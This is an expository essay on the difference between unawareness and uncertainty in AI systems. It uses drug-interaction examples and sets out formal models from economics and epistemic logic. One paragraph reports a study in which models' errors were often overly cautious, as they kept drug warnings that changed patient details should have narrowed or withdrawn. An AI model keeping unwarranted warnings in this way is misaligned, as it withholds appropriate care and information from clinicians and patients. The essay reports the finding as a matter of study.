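# Unawareness and Uncertainty as Different Failures in AI Systems

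## Being uncertain and being unaware

In economics and logic, unawareness means not having a possibility in mind. It differs from uncertainty, which means having the possibility in mind but not knowing whether it holds. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made a version of the contrast famous in 2002 with the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which people in US defence procurement had used since the late 1960s. Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of unawareness since 1988. The contrast matters for AI because any system that gives advice works from a description of the world that can leave something out.

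A system that advises doctors on drug safety might be asked whether a patient who takes spironolactone, a medicine for heart failure and high blood pressure, can safely take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Each drug can raise blood potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heartbeat. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* lists this interaction among those that the tested models failed to identify.

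The system can go wrong on this patient in three ways. In the first, it works from a form with a field for other medicines that nobody has filled in. The system is uncertain because it has the variable but not its value, and it can still respond sensibly, for example by asking the patient or ordering a blood test.

If the system has no field for the patient's other medicines, it checks age, kidney function and allergies, finds nothing against the antibiotic and approves it. The other medicines are an *absent variable*, a relevant variable that the system's model does not contain, so the system will not request information about them.

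Finally, suppose the system is a language model. When a doctor asks whether the two drugs interact, it explains the danger correctly. But when given this patient's record, which lists spironolactone, it still approves the antibiotic. The interaction is an *unused variable* because the system can state it when asked but doesn't use it to decide.

All three systems may approve the same prescription, so the advice alone is not enough to identify which failure produced it. Each failure needs a different fix. An answer from the patient fills the empty field, but a system without that field cannot record the answer. More medical knowledge does little for a model that already has the relevant fact and does not use it.

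### States, events and probabilities

A *state* is one complete way the world could be. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book founded much of modern decision theory, defined it as a "description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undefined". The *state space* is the set of all states a model distinguishes. If the drug system tracks two yes-or-no facts, whether the patient's kidneys are impaired and whether the patient takes spironolactone, its state space has four states. An *event* is a set of states. The event "the patient takes spironolactone" contains two states, one with impaired kidneys and one with healthy kidneys.

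A *probability* assigns each state a nonnegative number, and these numbers add up to one. The probability of an event is the sum of its states' numbers, so the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. A system is *uncertain* about an event when its model contains the event but the system does not know whether the event holds.

Removing the medicine variable leaves two states, impaired kidneys and healthy kidneys. No set of these states picks out the patients who take spironolactone, so the smaller model does not assign a probability, even a low one, to that event or its negation. *Unawareness* of an event means that the agent does not have the event in mind, so it neither knows the event nor knows that it does not know it. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1999) makes it an axiom that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it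 is aware of the event's negation. For example, someone is aware that it might rain exactly when they are aware that it might not, and a person who has neither possibility in mind would be surprised by either.

They point out that standard decision theory lets a person be unsure which state is true but assumes "no ignorance about the state space". Savage knew that people restrict their attention to some states, and he called the restricted set a "small world". Schipper (2009) recalls in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* that Savage admitted he had no criterion for choosing one.

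The economist Burkhard Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In Schipper (2014), *Unawareness*, he adds it to an older distinction made by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision maker conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, the decision maker still conceives of them all but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, the decision maker does not conceive of some of them at all.

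Unawareness, as economists use the term, has no degrees. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes an agent as either aware of something or unaware of it. Unawareness also does not imply bad reasoning, and economists usually assume that unaware agents make no errors about the things they can conceive. For example, the drug system without the medicine field could do arithmetic over its two states without error.

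In ordinary speech, "aware" often means "knowing", as when a driver was aware of the red light, and neuroscientists use it for conscious experience. The formal sense is closer to "taking into account" and has nothing to do with consciousness. In this sense, a spreadsheet with no column for other medicines is unaware of them.

### Absent and unused variables

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives two everyday examples that help to distinguish unused variables from absent ones. A woman reading a cookbook knows the colour of her phone but is not thinking about it. The phone is like an unused variable, because she can answer as soon as someone asks. In the other example, a person meets a cousin they never knew existed. The cousin is like an absent variable, because no earlier prompting could have helped the person recall information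 they did not have.

In the phone example, the colour of the phone does not come up. In language models, a fact can also come up and still make no difference.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) found that relevant medical knowledge failed to come up in simulated consultations. One patient with diabetes had been vomiting and had skipped insulin, which is dangerous. When the patient first mentioned vomiting, none of the models given extra instructions for the consultation asked specifically about diabetes or insulin, and only one asked about major medical conditions. Once the patient disclosed the skipped insulin, every model recognised the risk and gave more urgent advice. The experiment was small, but the models plainly had the medical knowledge.

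The other pattern appears in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), which tested whether 28 models adjust a drug-safety rule to the patient. Mean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1% on questions with altered patient details. The models often acknowledged the new details in their written reasoning but kept the old judgement in their final answer. Many of these errors were overly cautious rather than reckless, since the models struggled most when the details should have narrowed or withdrawn a warning.

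Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured something similar outside medication in *GrandGuard*. They gave ten models 500 requests that are risky for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. When asked only to label the requests, most models flagged at least 60% as unsafe, and the best flagged up to 95%. When the models responded to the requests, the share of safe responses ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%, with gaps of up to 50 points between labelling and responding. Part of that gap may arise because the labelling task explicitly mentions safety, while a request about a ceiling light does not.

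The closest real counterpart to the drug-advice case is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a trial on patient records from England's National Health Service. A language model reviewed the medicines of 277 patients, and a clinician graded the results. Of 178 failures, 25 were factual errors and the other 153 were errors in applying knowledge to the patient's situation. The researchers concluded that the model had enough medical knowledge to identify relevant concerns in every patient who had a problem. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because the single clinician saw the model's output while grading, and the model missed particular issues in some of those patients.

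In one of Normand and colleagues' examples, a patient took ramipril, a blood-pressure medicine, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. The model flagged the pair as a duplication and recommended stopping one. Normand and colleagues count this among the gaps in the model's knowledge of British prescribing. But they had told the model in its instructions that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that no single prescription provides, so the error looks more like a failure to use that information than a lack of it.

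Some omissions start with missing information. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) argues that texts describe what a drug treats more readily than who must never take it, so a model may miss a danger because its training text never mentioned it. When a passage states the danger, models use it as well as they use a stated benefit. A model that lacks this fact may still have the relevant variable. If it represents both the drug and the disease, it may be able to consider whether one is dangerous with the other, and lack only the answer. The model would then be uncertain, or hold a false belief if it assumes there is no danger.

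A transcript often doesn't show why an AI system left something out. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a system that assessed medication safety without asking about over-the-counter medicines or supplements. Its working picture of the patient may have included nothing about supplements, or it might have discussed them competently if anyone had mentioned them.

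### Probability zero, ambiguity and false belief

A natural suspicion is that being unaware of an event just means giving it probability zero. Schipper quotes a referee who called this "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature, and he answers with an example about buying a firm. The firm may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose among three contracts, identical except for how they treat the lawsuit:

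| Contract | Terms | Buyer's payoff if there is a lawsuit | Buyer's payoff if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer bears the cost | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | Seller bears the cost | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Seller bears the cost, and the buyer compensates the seller if no lawsuit comes | 100 | 80 |

Let *p* be the buyer's probability for the lawsuit. The expected payoffs are 100 − 20*p* for contract 1, 100 for contract 2 and 100 − 20(1 − *p*) for contract 3. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 must have *p* = 0, which means being certain that there will be no lawsuit. That buyer will reject contract 3, which costs the buyer 20 if there is no lawsuit. Indifference between contracts 2 and 3 requires *p* = 1, so no value of *p* makes a buyer indifferent among all three.

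A buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit, and who reads past the clauses about it, sees a payoff of 100 in each contract and is indifferent among them. So an unaware agent has no attitude toward an event or its negation, whereas an agent that gives the event probability zero will bet against it. A drug system that is certain the patient takes no other medicine would bet heavily on that, while the system with no medicine field has no view to bet on.

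Schipper acknowledges a practical weakness in the test. The contracts mention the lawsuit, so offering them may make the buyer aware of it and remove the unawareness the test is meant to detect. Anyone who questions a language model about spironolactone has the same problem, because the question itself mentions the drug.

Ambiguity is easier to distinguish from unawareness. An agent with ambiguous beliefs lists both "takes spironolactone" and "does not take spironolactone" but cannot settle on a probability for either. It can still act cautiously, and might order a potassium test simply because one of the listed states is dangerous. An agent can be cautious in this way only if the dangerous state is on its list.

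False belief also differs from unawareness, although one common definition blurs the line. Suppose the patient's chart says "no other medicines" and the chart is wrong. The drug system already has a field for this information, so a correction only replaces the false value. Modica and Rustichini define an agent as unaware of an event when it does not know the event and does not know that it does not know it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) tests this definition on an overconfident investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is losing money and hiding this by fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it is not, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he thinks he has it. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has been thinking about it. This double ignorance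 accompanies unawareness but cannot define it, because someone with a false belief can have it too.

Holliday's investor also shows how the two failures can be connected. He may be overconfident about profitability partly because he is unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud. If someone described that fraud to him, he might realise that his checks hadn't ruled it out. Similarly, the drug system without the medicine field represents the event that the antibiotic is safe, and is confident about it because it does not represent another event that is relevant to the antibiotic's safety.

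Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that machine learning methods usually treat ignorance as low confidence over variables that the system already represents. If a relevant variable is missing, those methods "assign calibrated confidence to an incomplete or misspecified task frame", with no warning signal. This is a position paper, supported by a survey of agent designs rather than an experiment. Only one of the six families of designs they reviewed offered even partial support for finding what the task description had left out. In that family, the system and user share the initiative and clarify the task together.

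In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under a few plausible assumptions, the standard probability model cannot represent unawareness. Under those assumptions, a designer cannot fix this problem by adding "the system is unaware of this event" to the state space as another event.

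## Why a standard probability model leaves no room for unawareness

### Knowledge as an operation on events

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) treats "the agent knows this" and "the agent is unaware of this" as events in the same state space, S, as all other events. For each state in S, P gives a list of the states the agent considers possible when that state is true. The agent knows an event E at a state if E holds in every state on that list.

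The *knowledge operator* K maps an event E to K(E), the set of states at which the agent knows E. This set is also an event, so we can apply K to it. If ¬E is the set of states outside E, then K(¬K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it does not know E.

In the four-state drug system, suppose nobody has filled in the medicine field. The system can read the kidney result, so it always considers two states possible, one for each answer about the medicine. Let E be the event that the patient takes spironolactone. The system never knows E, so K(E) is empty and ¬K(E) is the whole of S. Every state it considers possible lies in S, so it always knows ¬K(E). This means it knows that it does not know E, which is ordinary uncertainty.

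The general property is *negative introspection*, which means that whenever an agent does not know an event, it knows that it does not know it. In symbols, ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)), where ⊆ means that every state in the left set is also in the right set. This property holds in the models economists use most, where the states fall into non-overlapping groups and the agent learns which group contains the true state.

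Unawareness seems to break negative introspection, the property that someone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Dekel and colleagues describe a man who signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. It would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about the regulations. The economist Oliver Hart had offered this example as something he failed to foresee with his own house. Several economists had therefore hoped to model unawareness by dropping negative introspection and keeping the rest of the state-space model.

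### The premises and the proof

Like K, the *unawareness operator* U takes an event and gives a set of states. U(E) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues allow any U that satisfies the first three conditions below, rather than defining U in terms of K. Their main result adds the fourth condition, which concerns only K. A ∩ B is the set of states in both A and B, and ∅ is the empty set.

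| Premise | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of E |
| AU introspection, or AU reflection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(S) = S | An agent always knows the event that contains every state |

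KU introspection is plausible because an agent that knew it was unaware of spironolactone would have to be both unaware and aware of it. It would be unaware because knowledge has to be true, and aware because recognising its unawareness would bring spironolactone to mind. AU introspection is plausible for a similar reason, since nobody can think about their own unawareness of spironolactone without thinking about spironolactone. Necessitation looks the most harmless of the four. S holds whatever happens, like "it is raining or it is not", so knowing S takes no information.

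Together the four premises imply that U(E) is empty for every event E:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. U(E) is an event like any other, so plausibility applies to it too. An agent unaware of U(E) does not know that it does not know U(E), which gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty. Its complement ¬K(U(E)) is therefore S, and ¬K(¬K(U(E))) is the same set as ¬K(S).
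4. By necessitation, K(S) is S, so ¬K(S) is empty. U(E) lies inside an empty set and must be empty as well.

KU introspection makes the sentence "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" true in every state. The sentence "it is raining or it is not" is also true in every state. A standard model identifies an event with the states where it holds, so the two sentences express the same event, S. An agent that knows the trivial fact about rain therefore also counts as knowing the fact about its own unawareness. But AU introspection and plausibility imply that an agent unaware of E cannot know that second fact, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

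Dekel and colleagues prove a companion result that replaces necessitation with *monotonicity*, the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows from an event it knows (if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F)). The first three steps still show that an agent unaware of E does not know S. Every event F implies S, so an agent that knew any F would also know S, and an agent unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing.

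### Watson and the silent night

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos. In state *a*, a human intruder comes and the dog barks. In state *b*, a strange dog intrudes and the cat howls. In state *c*, nobody comes and both animals stay quiet. Holmes infers from the silence that there was no intruder. Watson works out the truth when he hears a bark or a howl, but draws no conclusion from silence. He therefore considers only *a* possible in state *a*, only *b* in state *b*, and all three in state *c*.

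At *c*, Watson seems unaware that the dog would have barked at an intruder. The table works out what he knows about three events.

| Event E | K(E) | ¬K(E) | K(¬K(E)) | Neither knows E nor knows that he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}: a human intruder | {a} | {b, c} | {b} | {c} |
| {c}: no intruder | ∅ | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | ∅ |
| {a, b}: some intruder | {a, b} | {c} | ∅ | {c} |

Negative introspection fails at *c*, where Watson does not know {a} and does not know that he does not know it. The same holds at every further level, because applying ¬K repeatedly to {a} alternates between {b, c} and {a, c}, which both contain *c*. If being unaware of an event means lacking knowledge of it at every level, then U({a}) = {c}, which is the answer the modeller wanted.

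In this model, Watson is aware of his own unawareness. U({a}) is the event {c}, and the table shows that Watson always knows that he does not know {c}. He is therefore aware of {c}, and U(U({a})) = U({c}) = ∅. At *c*, then, Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of the event that he is unaware of the human intruder. He could not have that event in mind without having the intruder in mind, so by this standard he is aware of the intruder after all. His list of possibilities at *c* also suggests this, because it includes *a*. Watson fails to draw an inference from silence, which is a different fault from never having thought of intruders.

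### Weak necessitation and the meaning of "standard"

Giving up both necessitation and monotonicity allows some unawareness. Dekel and colleagues construct a variant of the Watson model in which, at *c*, Watson is unaware of {c} and {a, b} but still knows {a, c}. All three conditions on U hold. However, at *c* he is aware of S but doesn't know it, so he has a trivial truth in mind and doesn't recognise it as true.

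They rule this out with *weak necessitation*, ¬U(E) ⊆ K(S). An agent that is aware of E should at least know an obvious tautology about E, such as "E implies E". This premise is weaker than full necessitation because it doesn't require the agent to know tautologies about things it has never thought of, but it still restores the impossibility. By the earlier steps, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S), and by weak necessitation, ¬K(S) ⊆ U(F) for every event F. An agent unaware of one event is therefore unaware of every event, and by plausibility it knows nothing.

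Dekel and colleagues trace both results to two assumptions that define a "standard" model. Under the first, which they call *real states*, every statement is either true or false at each state, and obvious tautologies are always true. Under the second, *event sufficiency*, if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows one if and only if it knows the other, and likewise for unawareness. Event sufficiency merged the sentence about rain with the sentence about unawareness.

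Dekel and colleagues think dropping the real-states assumption is at least as natural as dropping event sufficiency, though event sufficiency may look more suspicious. In a standard model, each state is both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's own. If the agent has never thought of spironolactone, its own descriptions should leave the drug out, so "the patient takes spironolactone" is neither true nor false in them. Later models drop one assumption or the other.

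### How firm are the premises?

Necessitation is doubtful because real people do not know every tautology. Schipper points out that mathematicians work hard to discover new theorems, which would be unnecessary if they already knew all logical truths. But dropping necessitation alone achieves little. In *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*, Tada (2024) drops it while keeping monotonicity, and gives a three-state example where U is not empty. But in the only state where the agent is unaware of anything, it is unaware of every event and knows none, as Dekel and colleagues had already predicted for monotonicity.

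KU introspection is hard to reject on its own because, as Tada proves, it follows from plausibility if the agent's knowledge is true and satisfies monotonicity. Suppose an agent knew that it was unaware of E. By plausibility and monotonicity, it would know that it does not know E, and it would also know that it does not know that it does not know E. Since knowledge is true, the second implies that it does not know that it does not know E, which contradicts the first.

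The remaining premise is AU introspection, which Dekel and colleagues identify as the main source of conflict with models built on lists of possible states. Watson's model satisfies the other three premises and fails only this one. Tada credits the economist Satoshi Fukuda with suggesting in 2021 that a model can keep necessitation and still allow unawareness if it excludes AU introspection. But an agent in such a model, like Watson, can be aware of exactly which event he is unaware of.

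Avoiding the theorem's negative conclusion may not require abandoning a premise. Holliday, whose example of the overconfident investor appeared earlier, proved in 2024 that slightly weakening one key axiom is enough. He also proved that his models can represent any system of events with operators for awareness, knowledge and belief that satisfy some plausible axioms. These results suggest that the theorem's negative conclusion depends on a particular combination of axioms and doesn't rule out formal models of unawareness in general.

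Modica and Rustichini had reached a similar impossibility by combining their double-ignorance definition of unawareness with the *symmetry axiom*, U(E) = U(¬E), under which an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation. In 1993 they argued that a satisfactory model with symmetry requires weakening the usual rules of inference. In 1994 they showed that symmetry implies negative introspection if whatever the agent knows is true, the agent knows what it knows, and the usual rules apply. By their definition, the agent is then aware of everything.

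Tada's proof derives AU introspection from symmetry, an axiom that seems innocuous. On Modica and Rustichini's definition, being unaware of E is the same as being unaware of one's awareness of E. Symmetry lets one replace "awareness of E" with "unawareness of E". An agent unaware of E is therefore unaware of being unaware of E, which is AU introspection.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to the symmetry axiom, saying that he was aware that 1 = 1 but certainly not aware that 1 ≠ 1 is possible. Modica and Rustichini replied that the objection uses "possible" in two senses. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, supports the axiom with a comparison to maps. A map that can show Sydney on the coast can also show it inland, without any special symbol for "not".

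Dekel and colleagues objected to the definition rather than the axiom. In the Watson table, the double-ignorance definition makes him unaware of {a, b} at *c* but aware of its negation {c}, which violates symmetry. But Watson does know something about {a, b} at a third level, because he knows that he does not know that he does not know it. If unawareness requires ignorance at every level, he is aware of both events and symmetry holds. Their theorem avoids the dispute because it does not use symmetry, and because plausibility requires only that unawareness imply double ignorance, not the reverse. Holliday's investor, who is doubly ignorant because of a false belief, is therefore not a counterexample to plausibility.

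Whether Plausibility holds depends on what "unaware" means. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish attending to something from being able to conceive of it and from being able to process a sentence about it. Plausibility implies that an agent is aware of everything it knows, which is false if awareness means attention. Most people know that there are more than four stars in the universe, but few were attending to the number of stars a moment ago. Elliott similarly distinguishes four senses of awareness and defends a possible-worlds model for agents that lack the concepts needed to entertain a thought.

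Plausibility is the wrong premise for a missing variable that is merely unused, because a system may know the facts about that variable without attending to them. The premise fits an absent variable much better.

### Premises that hold only at some states

Fritz and Lederman also challenge Dekel and colleagues' assumption that the conditions on U hold at every state in the model. Some states may be included only to describe what the agent considers possible. For example, an analyst modelling rational traders who doubt each other's rationality must include states with irrational traders, but does not predict that any trader will be irrational. Fritz and Lederman ask why the conditions should hold at such states.

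They argue that the premises require an exception. An agent unaware of E does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. Modelers usually represent this with a state that the agent considers possible and in which it *does* know that it is unaware of E. KU introspection, which says that an agent never knows it is unaware of a particular event, has to fail in that state.

Fritz and Lederman's three-state counterexample carries over to Watson. His lists of possibilities stay the same, but U(E) is now {a, c} whenever E contains *a* and not *b*, and empty otherwise. At *c*, Watson is unaware of the human intruder, and all four premises hold. They fail at *a*, where he knows there is a human intruder and also knows that he is unaware of one. That is an absurd description of a person, but Fritz and Lederman do not offer it as a prediction. They note that the alternative proposed by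 Dekel and colleagues also contains odd states, in which "it is raining or it is not" can fail to be true.

This refutes the broad reading of the theorem, on which no standard state space can represent unawareness. But Fritz and Lederman also found an impossibility result that needs only one state. It assumes symmetry (an agent aware of an event is also aware of its complement) and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of E and of F separately. An agent aware of some event E is aware of "E and S", where S is the full state space, because the two are the same event. It is therefore aware of S and, by symmetry, of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F" for any F, so an agent aware of any event is aware of every event.

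Fritz and Lederman respond by rejecting the assumption about conjunctions when awareness means attention or the ability to conceive. Someone can attend to whether a dog barked without attending to whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. But the event "the dog barked" contains the same states as "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking then the dog barked", so under the conjunction assumption, a person thinking only about the dog would also be attending to the conditional about the pipe. Anyone who finds the assumption obvious is probably thinking of sentences rather than sets of states, and can keep it by giving up event sufficiency instead.

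### What follows for a Bayesian agent

A *Bayesian* agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. The theorem applies to this agent with little change if "knows E" becomes "gives E a probability of at least *p*", for some fixed threshold *p*. The whole state space always has probability one, so necessitation holds for every threshold, and the proof still works if the other premises hold for this kind of belief. Schipper notes that necessitation also holds for standard models of ambiguous belief, so replacing precise probabilities with vaguer ones does not allow for unawareness.

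Giving an event a low probability does not make a system unaware of it either. Suppose the drug system gives "the patient takes spironolactone" a probability of 2%, and is certain of its own probabilities. At a 90% threshold for belief, it does not believe the event, and it gives probability one to not believing it. The system therefore satisfies negative introspection about the event and so is aware of it, as it would be at any lower probability. New evidence can change the 2%, but updating only moves probability among the hypotheses already in the set.

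A Bayesian system can still leave out things that matter. The drug system with no medicine field has no event about spironolactone, so U has no such event to apply to. Someone with a larger state space can describe what the system leaves out. The theorem constrains how that person writes the description, but it does not imply that the system's conclusions about kidneys are wrong. It also does not apply to the vaguer thought that something is missing, because KU introspection only rules out knowing that one is unaware of a *particular* event. Whether a prior containing every computable hypothesis would leave anything out is a separate dispute.

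An unused variable fits into a standard probability model fairly easily. Fritz and Lederman start with an agent's full set of probabilities and select a smaller family of events that the agent attends to when it chooses. For the language model that knows about the drug interaction, the full set would include probabilities for the patient's medicines. The smaller family might contain only events about kidneys, so the probability of "takes spironolactone" would be undefined for that choice, not zero. Adding events to the smaller family would represent the doctor's reminder without changing the state space. This doesn't work for an absent variable, because the full set contains no events about it to add.

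## Formal models that represent unawareness

Theorists have found several ways to avoid the impossibility theorem by adding structure to the standard probability model. Schipper compares them using the sale of a firm, an example he first studied with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier in 2006.

The firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, but does not know whether it will happen. A potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation, a new use for the firm's product, that would raise the value by $20, but does not know whether it will succeed. The buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, and the owner knows this. The owner has never thought of the innovation, and the buyer knows this. If the buyer offers $100 a share, will the owner sell?

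An outsider who considers both the possible lawsuit and the possible innovation distinguishes four states, one for each combination. It is hard to build a model that lets the outsider use all four while keeping the innovation out of the owner's reasoning and the lawsuit out of the buyer's.

### Awareness as a filter on sentences

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal model in 1988. Their *awareness structures* keep a single state space and, as in a standard model, list the states that each agent's information leaves open. They also give each agent an awareness set at each state, which contains the sentences the agent is aware of. An agent *implicitly knows* a sentence if it is true in every state that the agent's information leaves open. The agent *explicitly knows* the sentence if it is also in the agent's awareness set.

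In the firm example, neither agent's information rules out any of the four states. The owner's awareness set contains "the lawsuit comes" and every sentence built from it with words such as "not", "knows" and "is aware of", so he can reason about the lawsuit and his own uncertainty. The buyer's set contains the matching sentences about the innovation. The owner also explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, because that is true in all four states and the lawsuit is the only event in the sentence.

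The owner is unaware of the innovation in all four states too, so he implicitly knows that he is unaware of it. But he does not know this explicitly, because the sentence "the owner is unaware of the innovation" mentions the innovation and so is not in his awareness set.

"The lawsuit comes or it does not" and "the innovation succeeds or it does not" are true in exactly the same states, but the owner is aware only of the first. Awareness structures allow this by giving up event sufficiency, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them.

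An awareness set can contain any sentences. Schipper suggests that a modeller could include "A and B" but leave out "B and A", to represent someone who reads a list of search results from the top and stops at the first good one. Economists usually restrict the set by assuming that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic statement in it, such as "the lawsuit comes". Elliott objects that this is too strong, because someone who can think about a lawsuit may still lack the concepts needed to think about another person's awareness of it. The owner's knowledge about the buyer depends on his having those concepts.

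An observer writing down this model must have both events in mind and know which sentences each agent is aware of in each state, so neither trader could write it. Showing the model to the buyer would make her aware of the lawsuit, so a version from her point of view would have to leave out the lawsuit entirely.

### The dispute over implicit knowledge

Schipper finds implicit knowledge very hard to interpret when unawareness means a lack of conception. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity, "but unfortunately I am not aware of it". Some researchers define implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware. Schipper answers that becoming aware could also change the agent's information, so its new explicit knowledge might not match its old implicit knowledge. He adds that economists are interested in knowledge that can guide decisions and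 that experiments on people's choices could in principle reveal.

This objection is much weaker when an agent has a fact but does not use it. Schipper concedes in a footnote that his criticism is "not entirely fair", because Fagin and Halpern wanted to model agents that do not see everything that follows from what they know. The woman with the cookbook implicitly knows the colour of her phone in an ordinary sense, since a question is enough to make the knowledge explicit, whereas no question would have led Newton to state the theory of relativity.

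Fagin and Halpern's definition can count too much as explicit knowledge. Kubono and Tojo describe a student who has learned all the geometry needed to show that an angle is 30 degrees, but during the exam does not think of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. The exam asks, "Is angle x 30 degrees?" She implicitly knows the answer because it follows from facts she has learned, and the question makes her aware of the sentence. By the definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer, although she cannot work it out.

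The same problem would arise for the language model that can explain the interaction between spironolactone and the antibiotic but does not use it. The interaction and the patient's record together imply that the antibiotic is dangerous for this patient. If the doctor asks whether the antibiotic is dangerous, that conclusion enters the awareness set, and the definition counts the model as explicitly knowing about the danger even while it approves the prescription.

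Kubono and Tojo address this by treating states as indistinguishable to an agent when they differ only in matters the agent is unaware of. The student then cannot tell the actual state from a second state, in which an intermediate step of the proof is false. Nor can she use her other information to tell that second state from a third, in which the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge now requires truth in every state linked to the actual one by a chain of such pairs, so she does not explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees.

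Elliott's *possible-worlds awareness models* instead apply the filter to events (sets of states) and start from the agent's explicit beliefs. The agent implicitly believes an event if its explicit beliefs together imply the event and the agent can entertain it. Suppose the buyer learns that the innovation has succeeded. Her beliefs then imply that either the innovation has succeeded or a lawsuit will come. Elliott counts this conclusion as part of the *broad* content of her beliefs, which includes everything they imply, but not the *narrow* content, which includes only what she can entertain.

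He argues that an agent can be criticised for failing to act on the narrow content of its beliefs, but that lacking a concept is not irrational. Two maps of Australia illustrate the difference. If a map's key includes a symbol for kangaroos, the map represents any region without the symbol as having no kangaroos, but if the key has no such symbol, the same blank region carries no information about them.

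### Richer and poorer state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's *unawareness structures* use a lattice of state spaces, ordered by how much each can express, instead of awareness sets. The firm example needs four spaces. The last column of the table assumes that the lawsuit and the innovation are independent, that each has probability one half, and that their effects on the share price add up.

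| What the space can express | Number of states | Who reasons in it | Expected value of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | The outsider | $100 |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | The owner | $90 |
| Innovation only | 2 | The buyer | $110 |
| Neither | 1 | Each trader, as the other pictures them | $100 |

*Projections* connect the spaces by mapping a state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one, leaving out whatever the poorer space cannot express. For example, "lawsuit, no innovation" projects to "lawsuit" in the owner's space and to "no innovation" in the buyer's.

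The true state is one of the four in the richest space, but the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit space possible. An agent is aware of an event if the event can be described in the states it considers possible, and it knows the event if the event holds in all of them. The owner is therefore aware of the lawsuit but does not know whether it will happen. His two states do not include the innovation, so he cannot even wonder about it.

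The owner can also reason about the buyer. At both of his states, the buyer considers possible only the single state in the poorest space, so he knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit. The model needs a space below his own to represent this knowledge. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model gives a single agent one poorer space at each state. If the owner had to picture the buyer within that space, he would have to regard her as aware of the lawsuit.

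The lawsuit comes in three of the lattice's nine states, does not come in another three, and is undefined in the remaining three. The model thus gives up the real-states assumption. Holliday points out the drawback that some ordinary laws of logic fail for events in the model. Normally, "the lawsuit comes" is the same event as "the lawsuit comes, and either the lawsuit comes or the innovation succeeds". In the lattice they are different events, because the longer description needs a richer space.

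An observer must be aware of both the lawsuit and the innovation to write down the whole lattice, but the owner could write down the lawsuit space and the poorest space without learning anything new. Unlike an awareness structure, the model therefore contains each agent's own view of the situation.

Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that, under the assumptions economists usually make about awareness, awareness structures and unawareness structures can describe exactly the same facts about explicit knowledge and awareness. Observations about these facts therefore can't favour one approach over the other. The choice depends on whether a modeller wants to represent each agent's own view and whether implicit knowledge matters for the problem.

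### Does the owner sell?

Given the expected values in the table, the sale goes ahead. The owner values a share at $90 and is glad to sell for $100, and the buyer values it at $110 and is glad to buy. Each thinks the other believes the firm is worth exactly $100 and is indifferent, so neither finds the other's willingness to trade suspicious.

Differences in information alone would not produce this trade. Standard no-trade theorems apply to two agents who start from the same probabilities and then receive different information. If both are certain that both are willing to trade, certain that both are certain of this, and so on, the theorems imply that they are indifferent to trading. The owner and buyer have compatible probabilities and meet this condition, yet both strictly prefer to trade. Unawareness can therefore affect behaviour differently from a lack of information.

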